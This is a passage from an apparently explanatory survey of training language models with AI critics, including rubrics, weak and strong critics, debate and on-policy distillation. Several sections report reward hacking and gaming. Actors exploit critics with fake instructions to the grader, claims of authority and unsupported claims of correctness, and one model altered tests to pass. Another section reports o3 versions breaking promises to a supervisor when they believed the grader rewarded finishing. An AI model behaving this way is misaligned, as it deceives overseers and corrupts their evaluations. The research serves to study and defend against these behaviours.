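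At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the critic had just begun to credit and counted those that all three checkers rejected. This measures how much of the actor's current learning is exploitation. The middle column below gives the critic's errors on the untrained actor's answers.

| Critic and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Newly credited criteria rejected by all three checkers |
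|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | rising from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | rising from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, the weak critic wrongly credited about one criterion in ten before training, but by the end nearly two thirds of the actor's new credits were undeserved. On HealthBench, the actor trained with this critic peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the actor trained with the strong critic was still improving at the end. The pattern was the same for actors with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak critic.

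A stronger critic was the most effective defence in this experiment, but it still gave some undeserved credit. It made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as the weak critic, of the same kinds. Both critics gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or addressed the right topic without making the specific point required.

Even a critic that applies every criterion correctly can't penalise faults that the rubric leaves out. Strong models preferred the actor trained with GPT-OSS-120B as its critic to the original model when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original when they judged without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. Rubrics that mostly check whether something is present reward an actor for including more.

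The actor can also learn to fail a critical criterion and make up the points with easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) discusses grouping some criteria so that an answer earns credit for the group only if it meets all of them. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and repair a rubric's defects before training begins.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) keeps the rubric unchanged but ignores a random part of it at each training step. A generic criterion such as "well organised" may appear in the rubrics for many prompts, so an actor can gain credit on almost any prompt by opening with a tidy list. This trick works less reliably when the criterion counts only some of the time. The method scores all answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them.

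Related criteria can undermine this defence. If three criteria reward the same behaviour and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested dropping similar criteria as a block, which improved the results further.

Their critic was GPT-4o-mini, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the actors every 20 steps. The table shows Claude's scores for Qwen3-8B at their peak and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

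| Training questions | Criteria dropped | Peak score | Late average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by the end, compared with 21.5 points under ordinary training. An actor saved at its peak under ordinary training would have scored about ten points higher than the late average with dropped criteria.

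Stopping training in time is therefore the better defence, if the developer can tell when the peak has passed. The training critic's score can't be used to detect this because it keeps rising. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, but a developer can afford to check a small set of answers with it occasionally.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a second critic. They had the actor write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated the probability it assigned to those same answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the actor learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, the probability peaked within 100 steps of the three checkers' scores. No one has tested the method on an actor like the one that learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b.

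### Predicting which flaw the actor will find

It would be better to know before training which of a critic's flaws are dangerous. To study this, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a critic so that they could see when an actor began to exploit each one. They distinguish how easily an actor discovers a bias from how far it can exploit that bias.

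*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used a similar idea to make a prediction about flaws that critics already have. The actor, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved mathematics problems, and a critic compared each answer with the correct one. The researchers studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that some critics accept surprisingly often, such as stray symbols, bare claims of being correct and fake instructions to the grader.

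An actor can only learn a trick that it sometimes tries and the critic sometimes rewards. Lyu and colleagues therefore define the exposure of a pattern as

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a,$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p$ is the share of the actor's answers that follow the pattern, and $a$ is the share of those that the critic accepts. Exposure is the number of rewards that the pattern can expect to earn per step at the start of training.

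In one run with 256 answers per step, the exploits followed two main patterns. Some answers included claims to their own authority, and others included assertions that they were correct but no working.

| Pattern | Share of the actor's answers | Accepted by the critic | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| Unsupported claim of correctness | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |

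The actor began to exploit the first pattern at about step 60. The researchers had predicted step 82, with a likely range of 44 to 153. Judged by exposure, the first pattern is the greater danger, but a test of the critic alone would rank the second higher.

The actor exploited the critic in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The critic's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in 6 runs, and the actor's tendency to produce the pattern alone identified it in 2. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 increased sharply in frequency within the 300 training steps.

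Once one trick fills most of the actor's answers, exposure doesn't predict what happens next. The average reward in each group has risen, so another trick can spread only if the critic accepts it even more often. In three of four follow-up runs designed so that exposure and acceptance rate favored different tricks, the trick with the higher acceptance rate later replaced the first.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the untrained actor had solved in only one or two of eight attempts. This follows from the way GRPO compares answers. If the critic accepts a share $q$ of the answers in a group, the advantage of an accepted answer is about

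$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

On hard problems, the critics that the actor could exploit accepted about 20% of answers early in training, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of 2.0. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, which gives an advantage of 0.75. If a trick works equally often on both, training therefore reinforces it more than twice as strongly on hard problems, where an honest attempt usually fails. Not dividing by the standard deviation, as in some versions of GRPO, would not remove this difference. Training only on easy problems might avoid the danger, but it would also remove the problems the actor can learn the most from.

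The critics ranged from 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, and larger critics were not reliably safer. The table shows the four critics used in the core experiment.

| Critic | Parameters | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Hard-problem runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify | 0.5 billion | 98.5% | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 93.3% | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 1.5 billion | 96.7% | 3 of 3 |
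| R1-Distill-Verifier | 1.5 billion | 97.9% | 3 of 3 |

The smallest critic, which was built to check answers, was the safest. R1-Distill-Verifier is the DeepSeek model two rows above it, trained further as a critic. The further training made it more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to exploit.

Larger general-purpose critics had the same kind of weakness. Qwen2.5-7B accepted one of the worthless patterns on 69% of problems and another on 86%. Qwen3.6-35B rejected nearly all the patterns but accepted one on 84.7% of problems. The actor exploited this when it already produced that pattern often enough. The newer Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems, so Lyu and colleagues judged the risk too low to be worth a training run.

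Lyu and colleagues tried to prevent exploitation by rejecting the most dangerous pattern with a fixed rule, but exploitation still occurred in all four runs. In two, they blocked the pattern that the critic accepted most often, and this did not change which pattern the actor exploited. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the actor had originally exploited, and it switched to another after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. An audit of exposure is therefore more useful for choosing a critic than for patching one.

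The main limitation is that the actor rarely produced these patterns by itself. Before any preparation, only 19 of its 174,760 answers followed one, and it exploited nothing in the runs without preparation. To raise the rate, the researchers mixed the patterns into its earlier training data. The patterns made up about a quarter of the examples in most runs but only 3% to 3.8% in six further runs, where exposure again identified the right pattern every time. All the runs used one small actor and a list of known tricks. A more capable actor might invent new ones, as the Llama actor did.

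### Does training teach models to please their grader?

An actor can exploit a flaw in its critic without knowing that the critic exists, because reward makes any behavior that earns it more common. A more capable actor may learn the broader strategy of working out what the critic rewards and doing that. As long as the critic rewards what the developers intended, such an actor behaves exactly like one that follows their intentions.

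To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their grader. The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how a model had responded to the preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

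Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar change.

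Højmark and colleagues also used trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and had the grader conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader in each of these conflicts, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, training changed little, which makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

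Learning to cheat seems to strengthen the tendency. The researchers tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tasks by altering the tests. When they reversed the grader's stated preference between two ways of writing a list, this model's choices shifted toward the new preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar version of Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

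The grader in the documents was an automatic system for scoring code, not a stronger language model, so the study is only indirect evidence about model critics. The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also change a model in ways the researchers didn't measure.

If actors do learn to please a critic in this way, the defences against particular flaws will not be enough. Training on more varied prompts doesn't help if pleasing the critic and doing what the developers want both score well on every prompt. Højmark and colleagues suggest, but have not yet shown, that repeating their test during training could give an early warning, since a sudden rise might reveal that the grader is rewarding something unintended.

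## Must the critic be stronger than the actor?

A critic doesn't have to be stronger than the actor. Actors have improved with critics of their own size and with much smaller ones, although many of those critics had another advantage, such as training on human labels. Strength matters most when finding a mistake takes nearly as much skill as avoiding it.

### Finding errors and giving a useful signal

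The argument for a strong critic is that a better problem solver finds more errors in other models' solutions. A critic that can't solve a problem may reach a wrong answer and reject the right one. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning and judge one another's solutions. Better solvers were generally better judges, but this relationship was consistent only on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems, being a better solver did little to improve a model's judgments.

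The actor's strength mattered too, because stronger models make mistakes harder to spot. When GPT-4o filtered out answers it considered wrong, the performance gap between the actors Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.7%. With strong actors, or with very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o sometimes helped no more than Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

A critic may not need to be stronger than the actor, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. With only a calculator, a critic can reject the answer 28 to the cosine problem without knowing how to find 152, since cos 28° is about 0.88 and cos 568° is about −0.88. But this works only if the critic can detect the mistake without solving the problem. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) distinguishes false claims that conflict with arithmetic, a cited source or a formal specification from those that take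 the same expertise to detect as to avoid.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some evidence from very hard mathematics that the critic need not be stronger than the actor. Three models checked their own solutions, and each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a critic that approved every step would match the share written correctly, so beating that share shows only that each model flagged more wrong steps than correct ones.

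Training also doesn't need a critic that is always right. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does with an unreliable one. Let $p$ be the share of the actor's answers that are wrong, and let $J$ be the share of right answers that the critic accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. During training, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

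where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides whether the actor gets better or worse. Suppose the critic accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Then $J$ is 0.2 and the actor improves, although when half its answers are wrong it learns only a fifth as fast as it would with a perfect critic. Rad and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards. Its accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative.

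A critic can be right more than half the time and still provide no useful training signal. If 80% of the actor's answers are right, a critic that approves everything is right 80% of the time, but its $J$ is zero. The actor also has to succeed occasionally, because GRPO can only reinforce answers that the actor already writes.

Moderate error rates in the critic's verdicts may lower the actor's performance only slightly. In the coding experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the actor's best test score was 0.892 when the verdicts were wrong for 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. It was 0.869 when both error rates were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%. At 50% the verdicts are random, so 0.781 is roughly what the actor reaches with no information about correctness. Verdicts with 30% errors raised the score above that level by about four fifths as much as verdicts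 with 5% errors did, though each figure comes from a single random seed.

These results depend on the critic's errors staying random, and an actor that learns to exploit its critic can reduce $J$ during training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which a critic with 3 billion parameters initially accepted 80% of a smaller actor's right answers and 36% of its wrong ones. Later in training, the critic accepted 78% of the wrong answers, and the actor's accuracy had not improved. Across the pairs tested, more accurate critics were fooled less, but the study could not establish whether how much stronger the critic was than the actor had a separate effect.

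$J$ can also be negative from the start. In *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (2026), models compared their own classifications of emails with those of a stronger model. When at least one answer was right, they chose correctly only 25% of the time. They had no independent way to check the answers, so they presumably preferred the one that matched their own reasoning.

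### What small labelers can do

On summaries, Lee and colleagues found that larger labelers agreed with people more often and were less affected by the order of the answers.

| Labeler | Agreement with human labels | Pairs decided by position |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% |

On more than half of the pairs, the smallest model picked the same position in both orders, almost always the second.

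The actor lost surprisingly little from these worse labels. Lee and colleagues repeated their summarising experiment with PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a model the same size as the actor, as the labeler. Raters preferred the trained actor's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the large model's labels. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and after correction for length both figures were 59%. In a separate round of ratings, an actor trained with the large labeler and the same prompt scored 67%, so a gap of three points could easily be noise.

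In the direct-scoring experiment on helpful replies, the actor started as the same model as the critic, and it still improved.

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, went much smaller. Their labeler was OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, and their actors had 1.3 to 13 billion. They first trained the labeler with DPO on part of a set of human preference labels for dialogue. It then labelled the remaining pairs by comparing how much more probable each answer had become during its own training,

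$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{before DPO}}(y|x)},$$

and preferring the answer with the higher value. The actors trained on these labels did about as well as actors trained on human labels for the same pairs, and sometimes better. A large reward model scored the answers, and GPT-4, which compared them on 100 prompts, chose each kind of actor about half the time. No people judged the results.

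Larger labelers brought no clear advantage. For one actor, labels from OPT-125M, a 1.3-billion-parameter model and Llama-3-8B gave similar results, and OPT-125M did better than GPT-4. However, GPT-4 was only prompted, while the smaller models were trained on human labels that reflected these particular annotators' preferences, so the comparison with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of size. OPT-125M still needs some human labels, but with labels for only a sixteenth of the data, the results were close to those from full human labeling.

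OPT-125M's labels matched the human labels on just 60.6% of pairs. When Tao and Li trained an actor only on the pairs where the two sets of labels differed, its score still rose by 1.79 points over the original model, compared with 2.61 points when they used all the pairs. Their method also fine-tunes the actor to imitate the preferred answers before DPO. Much of the improvement probably came from imitating reasonable dialogue of any kind, so the experiment may be a weak test of label quality.

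Even so, there are good reasons why a labeler can be much worse and the actor only slightly worse. Agreement describes single labels, but the actor learns from thousands of them, and random errors partly cancel out. A label that is right with probability $a$ carries a signal proportional to $2a-1$, so the number of labels needed for a given precision is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(2a-1)^2}.$$

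By this formula, a labeler that is right 62.7% of the time needs about five times as many labels as one that is right 78.0% of the time. Lee and colleagues had 92,000 comparisons of short summaries, which may have been more than enough for either labeler. They also averaged over the two orders, which turned many of the small model's position-based choices into nearly neutral labels. The reward model trained on the small model's labels matched people's choices 66.4% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on the large model's labels. This gap is about half the gap between the labelers themselves, although the researchers measured the labels and the reward models on different examples.

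Errors also do less damage when the two answers are similar in quality. The reward model scored the preferred answer 2.27 points higher on average when OPT-125M agreed with people, but the answers were only 0.36 points apart when it disagreed. In 44.3% of the disagreements, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer OPT-125M preferred. The human label may be no more reliable than OPT-125M's on such pairs.

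This applies to short summaries and everyday conversation, where even a small model can recognise a clearly bad answer. It doesn't mean a small model could label proofs or medical advice, where its mistakes may be large and consistent.

### Advice that the actor can't follow

Unlike a label, a critique has to be usable as well as correct. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa et al., 2026) tested whether larger critics help a fixed actor more. For each of 1,000 writing tasks, the actor revised the same first draft using a critique from either a small or a large model. GPT-OSS-120B rated the critiques and how closely the actor followed them, and the benchmark's evaluator scored the drafts. The table shows the effect of switching to the larger critic, in points out of 10.

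| Actor | Change of critic | Quality of the critique | How closely the actor followed it | Extra improvement in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8B to 32B | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B to 32B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8B to 32B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8B to 70B | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B to 70B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |

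The larger critics wrote better critiques but improved the drafts only slightly. Giving the same critique to a larger actor helped more, adding 0.31 to 0.56 points. However, critiques generally had modest effects in these experiments. In a related test, a critique from GPT-OSS-120B improved Qwen3-8B's drafts by only 0.15 points, so an extra 0.09 from a larger critic is not negligible.

One task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters, conflict and themes. The 8B critic suggested adding a former rival, giving the mentor a larger role and showing how the hero's journey affected other people. The actor, Qwen3-8B, made most of these changes. The 32B critic proposed redesigning the story so that the symbolism, the villain's motives, the rival's story, the climax and the ending fit together. The actor added a few symbols and improved one exchange of dialogue,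 but it never connected the rival to the climax. GPT-OSS-120B rated the 32B critique higher than the 8B critique (9.00 against 8.33), but gave the actor a much lower score for following it (3.50 against 8.75). Kim and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter critic to suit the actor, Qwen3-8B. For each draft, the critic wrote four critiques and the actor revised the draft with each one. GPT-OSS-120B scored each draft, critique and revision together from 1 to 10. A high score required the critique to identify a real weakness, the actor to follow the advice and the revision to improve on that weakness. These scores were the critic's rewards under GRPO. The table shows how much different kinds of feedback improved the actor's drafts before the actor was trained, this time in points out of 100.

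| Feedback to the actor | Improvement |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | +0.97 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| Untrained GPT-OSS-120B | +1.49 |
| Trained 8B critic | +2.78 |

The content of the advice mattered, since a critique written for a different draft was worse than no critique. After DPO on successful revisions, the actor rose from 72.33 to 75.96 with the trained critic and to 75.41 with the untrained 120B critic. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, human annotators preferred the actor with the trained critic on 35 and the actor with the untrained critic on 7. The advice worked best for the actor the critic was trained with. A critic trained with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B raised Qwen3-8B only to 74.62. Alternating between training the critic and the actor raised the score to 76.72.

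Fitting a critic to its actor can therefore matter more than making it larger. But the 8B critic learned from the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, the model it later outperformed as a critic, so the experiment still relied on a strong model for training. A 120-billion-parameter critic trained the same way might also have done better than the 8B one.

### When the critic is weaker than the actor

A weak critic may still give a stronger actor a useful suggestion, such as checking a boundary case. The actor can then use its own knowledge to find the correction. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) began by testing this without training. The table shows the actor's accuracy on a single attempt and after one revision using the weaker model's critique.

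| Test | Critic | Actor | Actor alone | After critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | Phi-4, 14B | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | Phi-4, 14B | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The Qwen critic solved only 40% of the AIME problems by itself. Its critiques raised the actor's accuracy by 3.3 points, or two problems out of 60.

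Jin and colleagues did not test the actor revising its answer without a critique, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt. They did give the actor the worst critiques they could find, choosing where possible ones that had led it to abandon a correct answer. With four attempts per task, the actor succeeded at least once on 72.3% of IFEval tasks without critiques, 84.6% with ordinary critiques and 81.6% with the worst ones, so it seems likely that the second attempt explains some of the gain there. The quality of the critiques mattered more on the science questions, where the corresponding rates were 74.7%, 77.3% and 68.2%, so bad critiques did harm.

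To make the improvement permanent, the researchers trained the actor on its own behaviour after a critique. The actor writes eight answers to each question, the weak model critiques them, and the actor revises each answer. A critique is kept only if the revision is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. A frozen copy of the actor, with the critique $f$ in its prompt, then acts as the teacher. It reads the actor's original answer $y$ and gives a probability for every possible next token at each point. The actor learns to match these probabilities without seeing the critique, by minimising

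$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot\,|\,x, f, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. After each round, the improved actor writes new answers and the weak model critiques those.

On IFEval, the 14-billion-parameter actor's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still at that level at the end of training. On 121 held-out science questions, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter actor with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the last round. Neither result shows that a weak critic alone can supervise a stronger actor, because the filter had information about which revisions were correct. An actor trained on correct revisions made without critiques might have improved as much.

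### When no stronger model exists

The strongest model has no stronger critic, but its developers can let a copy of it reason for longer before judging. Liu and colleagues found that critics that reason can train better actors, although actors can still exploit them. More computation doesn't always help. When Lee and colleagues had their labeler write 16 explanations for each judgement and averaged the verdicts, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. Sampling varied explanations required more randomness, which may have made each explanation worse.

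Developers can also give the critic a reference answer, or tools like the ones OpenAI's code reviewer uses. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* notes that checking works best with such outside evidence, and that models that correct themselves without it can get worse. But tools can check only some kinds of work, and unsolved problems have no reference answers.

A weaker model can also make the final judgement with help from the strong one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one copy of a strong model answered a question and defended its answer. A second copy said whether it agreed and explained why, and a weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct. The last column compares this with a version in which the weaker model was given only the defence. The score is the average of the $F_1$ scores for recognising right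 and wrong answers.

| Strong model | Weaker judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |

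The critique helped in three of the five pairings, mostly by reducing the share of wrong answers the judge approved, which fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. This is valuable for training, where each false approval rewards a mistake. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a single critique is enough.

Elasky and colleagues found that pairings benefited only when the model writing the critique was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critique's claims instead of trusting them. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the strong model was hardly better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critique to read. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairings benefited, since it was about the same for the larger Qwen pair as for the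 GPT-OSS pair.

A developer can test for both conditions before relying on a weaker judge. But the rule is based on only five pairings, so it is still a hypothesis. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles with answers that a program could check. The researchers also measured only the accuracy of the judgements and did not train an actor on them.

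## Would the stronger model do more good as a teacher?

A model that can tell a good answer from a bad one can often write a good answer itself, so a developer could instead use the stronger model as a teacher, which writes answers for the actor to imitate. Comparisons made sense when people did the work, because most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write one. With a language model, a comparison can cost as much as an answer or more. If a prompt has 200 tokens and each answer has 300, writing one answer costs 2.4 cents at the 2023 GPT-4 prices that Lee and colleagues used. Reading the prompt and two answers also costs 2.4 cents, or 4.8 cents if the critic judges the pair in both orders.

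### Imitating GPT-4 or learning from its feedback

Many open models of 2023, including Zephyr, first imitated answers from GPT-3.5 and then learned from the preferences of the stronger GPT-4. Any improvement in the second stage could come from the feedback or simply from the use of a better model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, separated these explanations by using GPT-4 as a teacher that wrote answers, a critic that chose the better of two answers, and an evaluator that judged the trained models.

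The actors started as base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. They came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. The researchers took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public dataset with answers from GPT-3.5, and trained each base model in two ways:

- **Imitation.** The actor learned to reproduce GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.
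- **Feedback.** The actor imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%.

The experiments used only 10% of the prompts for the first stage because additional examples had hardly improved a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Each preference pair contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the actor, which worked better than taking both answers from the actor. GPT-4 then compared the trained actors' answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

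Feedback often raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitation of GPT-3.5, and only Llama 7B gained much less. But imitating GPT-4 matched or beat the two-stage method for every base model. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4. When GPT-4 also wrote the first-stage answers, its feedback added little or nothing beyond imitation. Much of the improvement that developers had credited to feedback therefore came from making up for a weak teacher in the first stage.

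In the conference version of the paper, Sharma and colleagues added a test with a reward model and PPO instead of DPO. With PPO, feedback improved a Mistral actor by at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 under DPO, and the actor still scored roughly 20 points lower than with imitation of GPT-4. They suspect that their small computing budget limited PPO's performance, so this result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

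### Why imitation can win

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The teacher's choices centred on the 80th percentile of reward and the actor's on the 40th. One copy of the actor imitated 500,000 of the teacher's choices. Another learned from 500,000 comparisons between its own choices, labelled by the true reward. Learning from comparisons improved the actor, but imitating the teacher gave it a much higher average reward.

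The critic in this simulation is limited because it can only judge actions the actor takes. The 500,000 pairs contain a million actions, so an excellent action that the actor takes once in ten million attempts has only about a 10% chance of appearing. The simulation also suggests that if the actor sometimes took actions above the 80th percentile, a critic's feedback could make those actions more common and make the actor better than the teacher.

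This can't be the whole explanation for the language models. When Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of two actors, the base model affected the win rate far more than whose answers the critic had compared. Mistral 7B's win rate was 68.5% with pairs that included Llama 7B's answers and 71.1% with its own. Llama 7B's win rate was 47.6% with Mistral's pairs and 45.0% with its own.

Using GPT-4 as both critic and evaluator also makes the main result harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues argue that this favours feedback, since the actor trains on the preferences of the model that later judges it. But in the later experiments on preference leakage, critics favoured actors that had imitated their text much more than actors that had only learned from their labels. This bias may explain some of GPT-4's preference for its imitators. The experiment also used only short, single-turn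 prompts and models from 2023 or earlier.

The result doesn't carry over to human feedback either. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who write example answers in bulk may not include much detail, even though they prefer detailed answers when comparing them. In that case, the actor can learn from human preferences to give detail that the human examples lack.

### Actors that already follow instructions

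A later paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), reports the opposite result with an actor that had already been through instruction training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 72-billion-parameter model from the same series served as either teacher or critic. The table shows scores on two tests of instruction-following.

| Further training | IFEval | InFoBench |
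|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Imitation of the 72B model | 69.8 | 73.5 |
| DPO, 72B critic with a plain score | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| DPO, 72B critic with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Training the actor to imitate the stronger model made it worse, and so did using the stronger model as a critic that gave each answer a plain score. The critic helped only when it graded the answer against a checklist of yes-or-no questions, a form of rubric. For some of these questions a program also checked the answer, so the gain was not due to the critic alone.

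The different starting points may explain the conflict with Sharma and colleagues. A base model still has to learn nearly everything about following instructions, while a tuned model has abilities that further training can damage. Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that even fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own answers lowered its IFEval score, although no text could match its existing behaviour more closely (*On-Policy Distillation*, 2025). The company explains that every small batch of text differs slightly from the model's average behaviour. Training on one batch therefore shifts the model a little, and the remaining text no longer matches what it would now write.

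### On-policy distillation

Imitation also doesn't teach the actor to recover from its own mistakes. An actor that imitates correct solutions to the cosine problem gets no examples of what to do after using the false rule. Thinking Machines compares imitation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. It compares reinforcement learning to playing without a coach and finding out only who won, and on-policy distillation to playing your own games while a strong player grades every move.

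The actor writes an answer, and the teacher reads it without writing anything. At each token, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write that token itself. The grade for token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability, $\pi_\theta$ is the actor's, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. If the actor gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the grade is log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79, and training makes the token less likely. If the actor gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the grade is +0.47, and training makes it more likely. These grades take the place of the advantages in an ordinary reinforcement learning update.

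The average grade is never above zero, and it is zero only when the actor's probabilities match the teacher's. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The actor gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The grades are −1.79 and +0.81, and the average, weighted by how often the actor writes each token, is −0.75. The negative of this average is the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between actor and teacher.

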